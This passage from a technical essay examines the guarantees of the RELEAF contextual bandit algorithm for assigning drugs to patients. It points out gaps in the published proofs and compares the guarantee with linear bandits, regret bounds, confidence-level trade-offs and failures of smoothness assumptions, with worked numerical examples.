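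Hoeffding's inequality in this form requires that the learner not use the outcomes to decide which trials to count. RELEAF meets this condition because it learns only in exploration steps, where its choice of drug depends on the numbers of trials and never on their results. This argument would not cover a version that also learned from exploitation steps.

The union bound adds up the chances of error over the D − 1 pairs that contain the relevant variable and over the |A| drugs. This gives the limit of 2δ/t⁴ for patient t stated earlier, and the limits for all patients add up to well below δ. The guarantee therefore covers the whole run, but only because the required number of trials rises with ln t. If the requirement were fixed, each patient would carry the same small risk, and the risks would add up without limit.

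Tekin and van der Schaar use a larger threshold than they need. If we halve it, the chance of error at patient t shrinks like 1/t² instead of 1/t⁴, but the total is still below δ.

The last part of the proof covers the case where an irrelevant variable also passes the test and the learner chooses it. If kidney function declines with age, for example, the pairs containing either variable may agree equally well. Let r be the relevant variable and c the one the learner chose. The learner picked c because its averages differed least, so they differ by no more than r's do, which is at most 3Ls. The pair made up of r and c belongs to both variables, so its average is within 3Ls of any average for r and any average for c. Estimates based on c are therefore within 6Ls of estimates based on r. Estimates based on r are within 2Ls of the patient's own expected reward, which allows for her being up to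 Ls/2 from the midpoint value, so the total error is at most 8Ls.

So RELEAF can be wrong about which variable matters and still be roughly right about the drug.

Finally, the learner gives the drug with the highest estimate. At worst, it overestimates this drug by 8Ls and underestimates the best one by 8Ls′, where s and s′ are the lengths of the patient's intervals on the two drugs' relevant variables. With probability at least 1 − δ, every exploitation step therefore satisfies

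$$\mu^*_t-\mu_t(a_t)\;\le\;8L(s+s').$$

This is the main part of Theorem 1 and the precise meaning of the guarantee that RELEAF will "never select suboptimal actions". If the two drugs differ by less than 8L(s + s′), the theorem does not determine which one the patient will get.

The factor of 8 is larger than necessary. The pair made up of r and c contains the relevant variable, so the pair's average is within 2Ls of the patient's expected reward. Any average for c differs from the pair's average by at most 3Ls. The total error is therefore at most 5Ls, and the loss is at most 5L(s + s′). Tekin and van der Schaar do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the inequalities in their proof.

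### Several relevant variables

For the same reason, when a drug depends on two variables, the learner must compare candidate pairs, and to link the true pair with a wrongly chosen one it needs records of patients who match on all four variables. In general, with up to m relevant variables per drug, RELEAF keeps records for groups of 2m variables. In their first paper, Tekin and van der Schaar had suggested groups of m + 1, which is the same for m = 1 but too small to hold all four variables when m = 2.

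The number of cells rises quickly. With nine variables and two relevant ones per drug, there are 126 groups of four variables. If each variable's range is divided into eight intervals, each group has 4,096 cells, for a total of about 516,000. The hospital must also give the learner an upper limit on the number of relevant variables, and the theory covers only cases in which fewer than half of the variables are relevant.

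### Can the hospital choose the tolerance?

In Theorem 1, the permitted loss depends on the length of the intervals when a patient arrives. A hospital would rather set a tolerance ε and have the learner stay within it from the first exploitation step. To allow this, Tekin and van der Schaar start RELEAF with short intervals, at level ⌈log₂(3L/(2ε))⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. No interval is then longer than 2ε/(3L). They claim in Theorem 4 that, with probability 1 − δ, the loss in every exploitation step is at most ε.

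As noted earlier, the paper's proof does not establish this, and Theorem 1 gives only 16L × 2ε/(3L) = 32ε/3. Besides the error in comparing two estimates, the proof in the appendix does not cover cases where the patient is not at the midpoint of her interval or where the learner has chosen an irrelevant variable.

A small example shows that the loss can exceed ε, so the problem is more than a missing proof. Let L be 1 and ε be 3/32, about 0.094, so that the starting intervals have length 1/16. Suppose that age alone determines each patient's recovery score under either drug, with no randomness. Across one age interval, drug A's score rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while drug B's falls from 0.51 to 0.45. If all the patients the learner has treated in this interval were at its lower end, drug B looks better by 0.01. The next patient is at the upper end, gets drug B, and loses 0.11, which is more than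 ε. Tekin and van der Schaar state their theorem for patients arriving in any order, so it should cover this case.

The remedy suggested earlier, entering a smaller ε, amounts to starting with shorter intervals. At level ⌈log₂(16L/ε)⌉, no interval is longer than ε/(16L), so Theorem 1 limits the loss to ε. With the factor of 5 instead of 8, level ⌈log₂(10L/ε)⌉ is enough. Neither correction appears in the paper, but both follow from its inequalities.

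For ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the published rule starts at level 4, with intervals of length 1/16. The repaired rule starts at level 8, with intervals of length 1/256, and each drug then needs about 256 times as many trials in every cell. With the factor of 5, each drug needs 64 times as many.

### An example with 50,000 patients

Tekin and van der Schaar's tests of RELEAF included one on a breast cancer dataset with 50,000 cases, nine variables and two possible actions. We can ask what Theorem 1 guarantees for a hospital with a dataset of that size when δ = 0.05, L = 1 and ρ = 2 + 2√2 (about 4.83), the value that balances their two regret bounds.

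An interval splits once it has received 2^(ρl) patients. For this ρ, the numbers are as follows:

| Level | Length of interval | Patients before it splits | Theorem 1's limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 29 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 808 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 22,936 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 651,637 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the patient's intervals on both relevant variables have the same length. Intervals shrink fastest if all patients have nearly identical values and so fall into the same interval. Even then, it takes 23,774 patients to reach level 4, and the remaining 26,226 are far too few to reach level 5. The limit on the loss never falls below 1. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, even a learner that always chose the worst drug would stay within that limit.

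With the factor of 5, the limit at level 4 is 0.625. That excludes some worse treatments, but it would still allow a drug that cures 30 per cent of patients when another cures 90 per cent.

In this most favourable case, RELEAF explores until about patient 4,500 and then mostly exploits. At patient 23,775 the intervals split, and the learner starts with empty records and explores again until about patient 40,700. If the hospital had known that its patients were so alike, it could have used the fixed plan. After 877 patients per drug, that plan would have limited the loss to 0.225: 0.1 for estimation error, plus 1/16 per drug for the remaining differences between patients.

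The result is worse in a more realistic case, where patients are spread evenly over each variable and the variables are independent. After 50,000 patients, the intervals have length 1/8 and each cell has received about 780 patients. The threshold at that point is 2,139 trials per drug, or 4,278 patients per cell. RELEAF never exploits, so its guarantee covers none of the 50,000 patients.

Changing L does not help. If expected rewards vary more slowly and L is 0.1, the limit on the loss at level 4 drops to a useful 0.1. But the learner then needs estimates ten times more accurate, which take a hundred times as many trials, so it never exploits within 50,000 patients, even when they are all alike.

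Waiting for more patients does not solve the problem either, because even with L = 1 and identical patients, Theorem 1's limit first falls below 1 after about 675,000 patients and below 0.1 after more than 15 billion.

These figures come from a proof that covers the worst possible patients and outcomes, and the algorithm may do much better on ordinary data, as Tekin and van der Schaar point out. In their tests they divided the threshold by 5,000, which at level 4 means two trials per drug in each cell instead of about 8,550. The guarantee does not apply to results obtained with this lower threshold.

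### Relevance without separate exploration steps

Part of the problem is that RELEAF uses none of its averages until all of them are accurate. Turğay and his co-authors, including Cem Tekin, who also worked on RELEAF, removed this requirement in CMAB-RL. This algorithm divides each variable into equal intervals at the start, basing their number on the expected number of patients, and never splits them. Each average has a margin of uncertainty u that shrinks as its trials accumulate. These margins build on Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' confidence intervals and, like them, hold at all times at once, so the learner can use every outcome it observes.

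A variable now passes the relevance test if its averages differ by no more than their combined margins, plus an allowance for real differences between patients in the same cell. When the learner has few trials, the margins are wide and almost any variable passes. As trials accumulate, the margins narrow and the test becomes stricter.

CMAB-RL then adds five times the widest margin to each treatment's estimate and picks the treatment with the highest total. A rarely tried treatment has a wide margin, so more is added to its estimate. This rule, which researchers call optimism in the face of uncertainty, makes the learner try neglected treatments without reserving any steps for exploration. The algorithm can also handle treatments that are combinations, such as several drugs in different doses, of which only some matter.

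Turğay and colleagues prove a better limit on total regret than RELEAF's, and it holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T for T patients. But their algorithm has no exploitation steps, so staff can no longer promise a patient that the learner has finished experimenting on people like her.

Their proof also limits the loss for each patient, and this limit might replace that promise. With one relevant variable per drug, the limit is 10L/m + 10u, where m is the number of intervals per variable. For the hospital in our example, m is 15, so the first term is 0.67. The second term would be at least 0.45 even if all 50,000 patients had received the same drug and belonged to the same cell. The sum is above 1, so this limit doesn't rule out any possible loss either.

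### Assuming a straight line

Both algorithms need so many patients because they assume little about how a drug's effect varies. Data from fifty-year-olds helps with fifty-five-year-olds only if both ages are in the same interval, and it never helps with eighty-year-olds.

A linear model makes a much stronger assumption, that a drug's expected reward is a weighted sum of the patient's variables. Each additional year of age, for instance, always changes the chance of a cure by the same amount. With nine variables, the learner has to estimate ten numbers per drug, the nine weights and a constant. Every trial of a drug adds information about its effect on all patients, not just those in the same cell.

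Goldenshluger and Zeevi developed a learner for two treatments on this basis in *A Linear Response Bandit Problem* (2013). In most steps it acts "myopically". It estimates the weights by least squares, which minimises the squared errors on past patients, and gives the new patient the treatment with the higher predicted reward. Used alone, this rule could abandon a good treatment after a few early failures, as the current-belief rule sometimes did in the simulated trials. The learner therefore gives a particular treatment at certain steps, regardless of its estimates. This forced sampling serves the same purpose as RELEAF's exploration steps.

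The number of forced steps can be small. *Truncated LinUCB for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) puts it at about (2/q) ln T for T patients, where q is a setting the user chooses. With q = 0.05, a hospital with 50,000 patients would need about 433 forced steps. The logarithm appears for much the same reason as in RELEAF's threshold. If the number of trials grows with ln t, the chance of a badly wrong estimate can shrink like a power of t. Choosing q is delicate because the learner explores too little to be reliable if q is too large, and the forced steps become the main source of regret if it is too small.

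Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove that the regret of their method grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, and that no method can do better on every problem of this kind. But even under the best policy, the number of patients who receive the worse treatment grows much faster, as the square root of the total.

The two rates are consistent because most of the mistakes are tiny. After t patients, the estimates are off by roughly 1/√t, so the learner mainly misjudges patients for whom the two treatments differ by less than that. The proof assumes that these borderline patients are uncommon enough to make up only about 1/√t of all patients. Each one who is misjudged loses at most about 1/√t in the chance of a cure. If we take these rough sizes literally and add them up over 50,000 patients, about 450 receive the worse treatment, but together they lose only about 11 cures.

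A guarantee about exploitation steps therefore needs its tolerance ε here too, if only for the borderline patients.

Variety among patients can also help the learner. If each treatment is better for some patients, the learner keeps using both in ordinary care, and in a linear model those outcomes improve its predictions for everyone else. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* proves that, with two treatments and linear effects, no method can keep the expected number of inferior choices bounded unless the patients' variables are diverse enough.

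*Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates* (Bastani and Bayati, 2015) applies the linear model to patients with many recorded variables, including genetic ones, of which only a few predict whether a decision succeeds. It keeps the forced sampling but replaces least squares with the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. The limit on regret grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of variables, so recording a thousand useless measurements adds little to that limit.

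These results for linear models all limit the expected regret, but none guarantees, at a confidence level the user chooses, that every unforced step will be within ε of the best. A hospital could obtain such a guarantee by putting the time-uniform intervals that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues designed for linear regression around the estimated weights. But the guarantee would then depend on the cure rate being linear in the patient's characteristics. If a drug works best in middle age and poorly in the young and the old, a learner that fits one weight for age may predict almost the same cure rate for everyone, and further trials will not correct the error. RELEAF, which keeps separate averages for each age interval, would eventually detect the difference.

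## What does the guarantee cost in regret?

The exploitation guarantee doesn't cover patients treated in exploration steps, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many cures the learner will lose in total. Regret includes those patients too. A stronger guarantee usually means more regret, but how much more depends on whether we measure the loss in a typical run or the mean loss over all runs.

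### A regret that stops growing

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used their time-uniform intervals to build a learner called UCB(δ), where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". It gives each patient the drug whose interval has the highest upper end. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its total regret never exceeds

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\left(3\Delta_i+\frac{16}{\Delta_i}\ln\frac{2K}{\Delta_i\,\delta}\right),$$

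where K is the number of actions and Δᵢ is the gap of action i. The number of patients does not appear in the formula. With the stated probability, then, the regret stays below a constant however long the learner runs.

The proof assumes that all the intervals are valid. For our two drugs, with cure rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the upper end of drug A's interval is then never below 0.6, and the upper end of drug B's is at most 0.5 plus twice its half-width. Once drug B's half-width is less than 0.05, half the gap between the cure rates, drug B cannot have the higher upper end. This half-width depends only on how many patients have taken drug B, so it does not widen again while the learner gives everyone drug A.

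With δ = 0.05, that happens after 1,576 patients. In at least 95 per cent of runs, then, drug B costs the hospital at most 158 cures, whether it treats ten thousand patients or ten million. With δ = 0.001 the limit is about 240 cures. (The published formula gives about 1,070 cures for δ = 0.05, which is more than the 1,000 that 10,000 patients could lose if all of them received drug B. It allows for outcomes with twice the spread of a cure-or-no-cure result, and it is looser than the argument behind it.)

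### Why must expected regret keep growing?

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that the expected regret of any reasonable learner grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of patients, which seems to contradict the result for UCB(δ). Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a general version of the bound. For two drugs, it says that the expected number of patients on drug B must eventually be at least

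$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{kl}(0.5,\,0.6)},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The quantity kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from a drug with cure rate p become distinguishable from those of a drug with cure rate q. Here it is about 0.0204, so the bound is 49 ln T patients. For 10,000 patients, that is about 451 patients on drug B and 45 lost cures. Every tenfold increase in the number of patients adds about 11 lost cures.

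The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on the better drug too early. If drug B's true cure rate is slightly above 0.6, it is the better drug, but its first N patients could still do badly enough to suggest a cure rate of 0.5. The chance of this is roughly e^(−0.0204N). A learner that gave up on drug B at that point would lose a little on every later patient. For its expected loss to stay small as T grows, the chance of this mistake must shrink about as fast as 1/T, so N must grow like ln T.

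UCB(δ) does not meet this requirement, because it stops testing drug B after a number of patients that depends on δ but not on T. The Lai and Robbins bound applies only to learners whose expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem, and UCB(δ) with fixed δ does not guarantee this. In a failed run, drug A may do so badly at first that its whole interval falls below drug B's true cure rate. Drug A is then never given again, so its interval stops changing and each later patient adds 0.1 to the regret. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that expected regret may therefore be as high as δT.

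For our two drugs and δ = 0.05, the limit on expected regret is 158 cures plus 0.005 per patient, which is 208 for 10,000 patients and 5,158 for a million. Setting δ = 1/T restores logarithmic growth, with limits of about 288 for 10,000 patients and 383 for a million. Dann and colleagues found the same conflict between a finite number of mistakes and slowly growing expected regret.

The figure of 45 lost cures applies to the very long run, and a good learner's regret can be well below it over any period anyone is likely to observe. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz show that regret at first grows almost in proportion to the number of patients, while the learner has too little data to favour any action. The growth becomes logarithmic only after a transition. They warn that applications may never reach this last phase, especially with many actions. In their simulation of Thompson sampling with six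 actions, whose success rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.05, regret grew almost linearly at first.

Extra knowledge can remove the logarithmic growth in regret. Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, consider a company that knows its returns without a new form of advertising but not its returns with it. The medical equivalent is a hospital that knows from long experience how well its old drug works and is trying a new one. If the new drug is better, the learner soon gives it to almost everyone, and their results confirm that it beats the old drug's known cure rate. Expected regret then stays finite. If the new drug is worse, results from patients on the old drug give no information about the new one, so the learner must keep trying the new drug now and then, and regret again grows logarithmically. In general, their learner achieves finite expected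 regret when results from the best action alone show that it is the best.

### Which confidence level loses the fewest cures?

The trade-off is easy to calculate for the fixed plan with n patients per drug. Its expected regret is at most

$$n\Delta+\delta\,(T-2n)\,\Delta .$$

The first term is the loss during the trial. The second is the loss if the trial picks the wrong drug, multiplied by the largest permitted chance of that. For 10,000 patients and a gap of 0.1, with n taken from the sample-size formula for a tolerance of 0.1, the results are as follows:

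| δ | Patients per drug in the trial | Cures lost in the trial | Expected further loss, at most | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 | 60.0 | 176.0 | 236.0 |
| 0.05 | 877 | 87.7 | 41.2 | 128.9 |
| 0.025 | 1,016 | 101.6 | 19.9 | 121.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,659 | 165.9 | 0.7 | 166.6 |

Halving δ always adds about 139 patients per drug to the trial, which means 14 fewer cures, but it also halves the loss from choosing the wrong drug. So halving δ is worthwhile as long as the loss from choosing the wrong drug is above about 28 cures before the halving. The total loss is lowest when δ is about 0.024.

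That number has no medical meaning, because it depends on how many patients are still to come. A wrong choice does more harm when it affects more patients, so the best δ would fall from about 0.17 with 2,000 patients in all to about 0.002 with 100,000. But a clinician who won't accept a one-in-six chance of settling on the worse drug won't accept it just because the hospital has fewer patients.

With 10,000 patients, a clinician who chooses δ = 0.001 instead of 0.025 is certain to put 643 more patients on drug B, but the permitted chance that nearly everyone after the trial receives drug B drops from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,000. Based on the figures in the table, the stricter level results in 45 fewer cures on average. Someone who has to answer for the one run that actually happens could reasonably accept that loss, though it is other patients who bear it.

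The table overstates the danger of a wrong choice. A trial with 877 patients per drug has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of favouring drug B, so the expected regret is about 88 cures, almost all of it from the trial. A hospital that knew the gap in cure rates could run a much smaller trial. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) derive a sample size for this case in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, assuming normally distributed outcomes. Adapted to cure-or-no-cure results, their formula gives 283 patients per drug. By the normal approximation, such a trial picks the wrong drug about 0.8 per cent of the time and loses about 36 cures on average, 28 of them in the trial.

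The other 52 cures are the price of the wide safety margin in the sample-size formula.

### Does it cost more to finish experimenting first?

A learner that explores for a while and then commits to one action is easy to explain to patients, but according to Garivier and colleagues it incurs more regret than necessary, even if it can choose when to stop exploring.

Suppose the staff know that one drug cures 10 percentage points more patients than the other, but not which one. They can alternate between the drugs and track the difference in cures, instead of fixing the size of the trial in advance. For 10,000 patients, the rule that Garivier and colleagues take from Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test is to stop the trial once one drug is 15 cures ahead. With true cure rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this takes about 149 patients per drug on average and picks the wrong drug about once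 in 439 trials. The expected regret is about 17 cures, less than half that of the best fixed trial.

A further saving is possible if the learner never has to commit. Garivier and colleagues work out the lowest possible regret for two actions with normally distributed outcomes of variance 1. In the long run it is C ln T/Δ, where C depends on what the learner knows and may do. The numbers in brackets convert this to lost cures for our two drugs and 10,000 patients:

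| | Trial of fixed size, then one drug | Trial that stops when the results allow, then one drug | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | C = 4 (92) | C = 1 (23) | C = 1/2 (12) |
| Gap unknown | no suitable size | C = 4 (92) | C = 2 (46) |

In both rows, committing doubles the regret. Garivier and colleagues explain that one action may look better at first but turn out worse, and a learner that has committed to it cannot go back. An unrestricted learner can switch to the leading action early, when the evidence is weak, because it can switch back later.

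The bracketed figures are only a rough guide at this scale. The best fixed trial loses 36 cures rather than the bracketed 92, and the sequential one loses 17 rather than 23. Garivier and colleagues point out that the true regret of the best fixed trial falls further below 4 ln T/Δ as T grows, although their ratio tends to 1.

When the gap is unknown, their rule for stopping the trial depends on how many patients are left. Adapted to our two drugs, it stops after t patients if the observed cure rates differ by at least

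$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(T/t)}{t}} .$$

If the observed difference stays at 0.1, this rule ends the trial after about 286 patients per drug. Waiting for the time-uniform intervals to separate would take 1,576 per drug at δ = 0.05. The rule has no δ for the user to set. It accepts weaker evidence as t approaches T, because a mistake then affects fewer people. That is reasonable if the goal is to maximize total cures, but a patient near the end of the run gets less assurance than one in the middle.

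Lattimore (2015), in *Optimally Confident UCB*, applies a similar idea to a learner that never commits. His algorithm narrows its margins of uncertainty as time passes, using ln(T/t) in much the same way, whereas ordinary UCB widens them. He chooses the confidence level to balance the risk that an interval fails against the regret from testing inferior actions too long. He finds ordinary UCB too cautious by this standard.

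The result that an exploitation promise doubles regret assumes that the learner uses the two drugs equally often until it commits. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) repeats the bounds and notes why this assumption is needed. If any way of sampling counted as exploration, an unrestricted learner could count its whole run as exploration, and the extra regret would disappear. So a learner could, in principle, avoid the doubling by favouring the leading drug during exploration. RELEAF does not do this, because its choices in exploration steps never depend on the drugs' results.

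### Low regret and reliable knowledge

Favouring the leading drug leaves the learner with less evidence about the others. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) distinguishes cumulative regret, which we have been using, from simple regret, which is the gap of the single action that the learner would recommend if it had to stop now. The paper illustrates the difference by contrasting a trial for a severe disease, in which the people being tested are also the people being treated, with tests of a face cream, in which only the formula that finally goes on sale matters.

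They prove that the two losses pull against each other. If a learner keeps its expected cumulative regret within a constant multiple of some function f(n) on every problem with yes-or-no outcomes, then for any set of at least three such actions with different success rates, all below 1, some ordering of the actions gives

$$\text{expected simple regret}\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D f(n)},$$

where D is a constant and Δ is the smallest gap. *The smaller the cumulative regret, the larger this lower limit becomes.* A learner with the best possible cumulative regret has f(n) = ln n, so its simple regret can fall only like a power of n. Testing all the actions equally makes it fall exponentially. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the result in a shorter form: simple regret is at least e^(−CR), where R is the cumulative regret and C is a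 constant.

The proof considers a run in which the best and worst actions have both failed every time, so the learner cannot tell them apart. The probability of such a run shrinks exponentially, but only with the number of times the learner has tried the two actions. If it has tried them rarely to limit regret, the run is still too likely to ignore.

The theorem needs at least three actions, so it does not cover our two drugs. But we can get a similar limit from an inequality that Garivier and colleagues prove in *Explore First, Exploit Next*. Suppose a learner eventually settles on one drug and, whatever the two cure rates are, has at most a probability δ of settling on the worse one. Compare the real situation with one in which drug B cures slightly more than 60 per cent. The learner must settle on drug A with probability at least 1 − δ in the first case and at most δ in the second. According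 to the inequality, only results from drug B can make the difference, so the expected number of patients on drug B must be at least

$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\delta,\,\delta)}{\mathrm{kl}(0.5,\,0.6)} .$$

This gives 130 patients for δ = 0.05, 338 for δ = 0.001 and 677 for δ = 0.000001, or 13, 34 and 68 lost cures. No method can be that reliable with fewer. The sequential test with 149 patients per drug and a failure rate of 1 in 439 does not contradict this, because it works only if the gap is known.

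As in the fixed plan, reducing the allowed chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million multiplies the minimum by only about five.

Bubeck and colleagues add that equal testing gives better final recommendations only when the number of trials is large. With small and moderate numbers, some strategies designed for low cumulative regret make better recommendations, because they concentrate their trials on the actions that could still be best. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) concerns the same two aims, as its title indicates, and the combinations at which neither can improve without harm to the other.

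### Runs that go very wrong

Fan and Glynn traced the very bad runs of low-regret learners to poor early results from the best action. A short calculation gives the probability of such runs.

Suppose an ordinary UCB learner adds √(ln t/(2N)) to the average of an action that it has tried N times in t patients. With probability 0.4ᵐ, drug A fails in each of its first m patients. Its average is then zero, and the learner will not return to it until the added margin reaches about 0.5, the cure rate of drug B, which happens around patient e^(m/2). Each further failure at the start therefore multiplies the probability by 0.4 and the waiting time by about 1.65.

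Because one shrinks and the other grows at a steady rate, the chance of neglecting drug A for t patients falls only as a power of t, roughly t^(−1.8). A wait ten times as long is about 70 times less likely. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed. If the chance fell exponentially with t, long waits would soon become practically impossible.

For our drugs, a wait of about 8,000 patients requires 18 failures in a row, which has a negligible probability of about 1 in 15 million. But if the learner's margin is 30 per cent narrower, nine failures in a row are enough to cause the same wait, and the probability rises to 1 in 3,800. A designer who narrows the margin to gain a few more cures in ordinary runs may not notice this added risk in a simulation of a thousand runs.

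Lattimore and Munos prove an upper limit of the same kind. Their learner has a setting, α, that widens the margins. For our two drugs and 10,000 patients, the chance that drug B receives more than 5,527 patients is at most about 1 in 1,400 when α = 3. When α = 4, the chance that it receives more than 7,369 is at most about 1 in 27 million. These limits are loose, so they give little information about how many patients drug B would actually get, but they do show that a moderately wider margin makes extreme runs much rarer while raising the limit for ordinary runs by a third.

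### RELEAF's two kinds of loss

When patients differ, the guarantee adds regret much faster. Tekin and van der Schaar bound the regret from RELEAF's exploration and exploitation steps separately, and the parameter ρ shifts regret between them. An interval of length s splits after (1/s)^ρ patients, so intervals split later when ρ is larger.

Long intervals make exploitation worse, because the learner pools patients who are less alike. Take the case in which patients are spread evenly over a variable. When the intervals have shrunk to length s, there are 1/s of them, and each has received about (1/s)^ρ patients. So T is about (1/s)^(1+ρ). The possible loss per patient is proportional to s, and over T patients it adds up to the order of

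$$T^{\rho/(1+\rho)} .$$

Long intervals also reduce exploration. Each pair of variables has (1/s)² cells, and every cell needs a number of trials proportional to (1/s)², apart from a logarithm. Together that makes (1/s)⁴. Intervals can shrink to about T^(−1/ρ) if all the patients fall into the same one, which gives the order of

$$T^{4/\rho} .$$

| ρ | Exploitation loss grows like | Exploration loss grows like |
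|---|---|---|
| 4 | T^0.80 | T^1.00 |
| 4.83 | T^0.83 | T^0.83 |
| 6 | T^0.86 | T^0.67 |
| 8 | T^0.89 | T^0.50 |

The two exponents are equal when ρ/(1 + ρ) = 4/ρ, which gives ρ = 2 + 2√2 and an exponent of about 0.83. Without any assumption about relevance, the best possible exponent with nine variables is 10/11, or about 0.91. RELEAF's exponent rises to 0.87 if each drug has two relevant variables and 0.90 if it has three. With four, it is 0.92, which is slightly worse than the best possible exponent without the assumption.

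The exploration bound is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the shortest intervals cover the whole range of every variable, whereas an interval can become that short only if all the patients fall into it. If we count how many short intervals T patients can create, the exploration loss is at most of the order T^(4/(1+ρ)), again apart from a logarithm. The two losses then balance at ρ = 4, with an exponent of 0.8. Tekin and van der Schaar do not make this improvement, which changes the result only slightly.

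With an exponent of 0.83, the average loss per patient falls slowly, like T^(−0.17), so halving it takes about 57 times as many patients. The bounds describe how the loss grows but are no use for predicting its size, because their constants are very large. With nine variables and L = 1, the published bound on the exploitation loss does not drop below one cure per patient, the most anyone could lose, until the hospital has treated more than 10²⁹ people.

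Tekin and van der Schaar suggest that a user might choose ρ to minimise the exploitation loss while keeping the exploration loss below a fixed limit, instead of balancing the two exponents. They mention prediction problems in which checking the right answer is cheap but a wrong prediction has serious consequences. This may be true of a learner that reads biopsy images, since exploring requires only an extra laboratory test. If the actions are treatments, the exploration loss falls on the patients treated in the exploration steps.

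A fixed tolerance ε raises the cost again. RELEAF then starts with short intervals, and the published bound on the exploration loss grows by a factor of

$$\frac{81L^4}{\varepsilon^4}=\left(\frac{3L}{\varepsilon}\right)^{4}.$$

For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the factor is 810,000. Halving ε multiplies this factor by 16, but it multiplies the number of trials in the fixed plan for identical patients by only four. Two of the four powers of 1/ε come from the accuracy each estimate needs, as in the fixed plan, and the other two come from the number of cells in each pair of variables. If the intervals started short enough for Theorem 1 to guarantee the tolerance, the factor would be (32L/ε)⁴, about 13,000 times larger.

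A hospital that is satisfied with its tolerance ε can avoid some of this exploration by making ρ very large. The starting intervals then almost never split, and once the learner has filled its cells, the number of exploration steps grows only with the logarithm of T. But each later patient may still lose up to ε, however long the learner runs.

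## What happens when the assumptions fail?

The failure probability δ covers only the chance that the patients the learner observed happened to do unusually well or badly, not the chance that an assumption behind the proof is false. If a hospital puts the chance of a false assumption at 10 per cent and δ is 0.05, the total chance of failure is at most 15 per cent, by the union bound. Cutting δ to one in a million would lower that bound only to just over 10 per cent.

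### A sudden change in a drug's effect

RELEAF requires a value for L, the limit on how fast a drug's cure rate can change between similar patients. Suppose drug A leaves the body through the kidneys. It cures 80 per cent of patients whose kidney function is above a certain level and 30 per cent of those below it, while drug B cures 60 per cent of all patients. The hospital enters L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. It starts with intervals that each cover 1/256 of the kidney scale, which is short enough for Theorem 1 to guarantee that tolerance.

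One of these intervals contains the cut-off, and the learner pools all the patients in it. If drug A's average there is above 0.6, they all get drug A, and those below the cut-off lose 0.3 each. If the average is below 0.6, they all get drug B, and those above the cut-off lose 0.2 each. Both losses exceed the tolerance, and more data only make the learner's estimate more precise for an average that describes neither group. The interval contains only about 390 of every 100,000 patients if kidney function is evenly spread, but the guarantee covers every exploitation step, so it is almost certain to fail in a long run.

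The hospital could enter a larger L to be safe. Making L ten times as large requires intervals a tenth as long, so each pair of variables has a hundred times as many cells, and each cell still needs about the same number of trials. If drug A's cure rate falls by 0.5 over a thousandth of the scale, L has to be at least 500, and if the rate jumps at a single point, no value of L is large enough.

Tekin and van der Schaar suggest in a footnote that a learner that does not know L could use an estimate that grows slowly with the number of patients, t. If the estimate is ln t and the true L is 10, the estimate reaches 10 at about patient 22,000. Before then, the learner can lose at most one cure per patient. That loss stays fixed as more patients arrive, so the regret still grows more slowly than the number of patients, which is all they claim for the idea.

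The exploitation guarantee is harder to preserve, because it must hold at every exploitation step, including the first. The proof does not apply to any exploitation steps RELEAF takes before the estimate reaches L. The staff cannot tell when that happens, because they do not know L. If L were 12 instead of 10, they would have to wait until about patient 163,000.

### Can the learner work out L from its data?

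It is hard to detect that a drug works worse in a narrow group of patients. Suppose drug A works equally well at every age except in one band, where its cure rate dips by 0.2 and then recovers. L limits how fast the cure rate can change with age, so the dip must cover at least 0.4 of the age scale if L is 1, 0.04 if L is 10, and 0.004 if L is 100. For two drugs and a tolerance of 0.2, the fixed plan needs 440 patients. To find that many inside the narrowest possible dip, the hospital would have to treat about 1,100, 11,000 or 110,000 people respectively. With much less data, it cannot reliably tell a drug with a dip from a drug without one.

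Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, proved a general result of this kind for estimates of a probability density, the curve that shows how common each value of a measurement is. If confidence intervals keep their stated coverage for every curve of a given smoothness, they cannot shrink at a faster rate when the true curve happens to be smoother, because they have to allow for the worst case. Low found an exception for some classes of curve whose general shape is known. A medical example of a known shape might be a drug whose benefit, for pharmacological reasons, never increases as kidney function declines.

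Several bandit researchers have found similar limits on regret. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) criticized existing algorithms for needing the smoothness of the reward function as an input, and argued that a strategy should adapt to its environment. But Locatelli and Carpentier (2018) showed in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* that when actions form a continuous range, as doses do, no strategy can achieve the best possible order of cumulative regret at every level of smoothness without extra information, such as the expected reward of the best dose.

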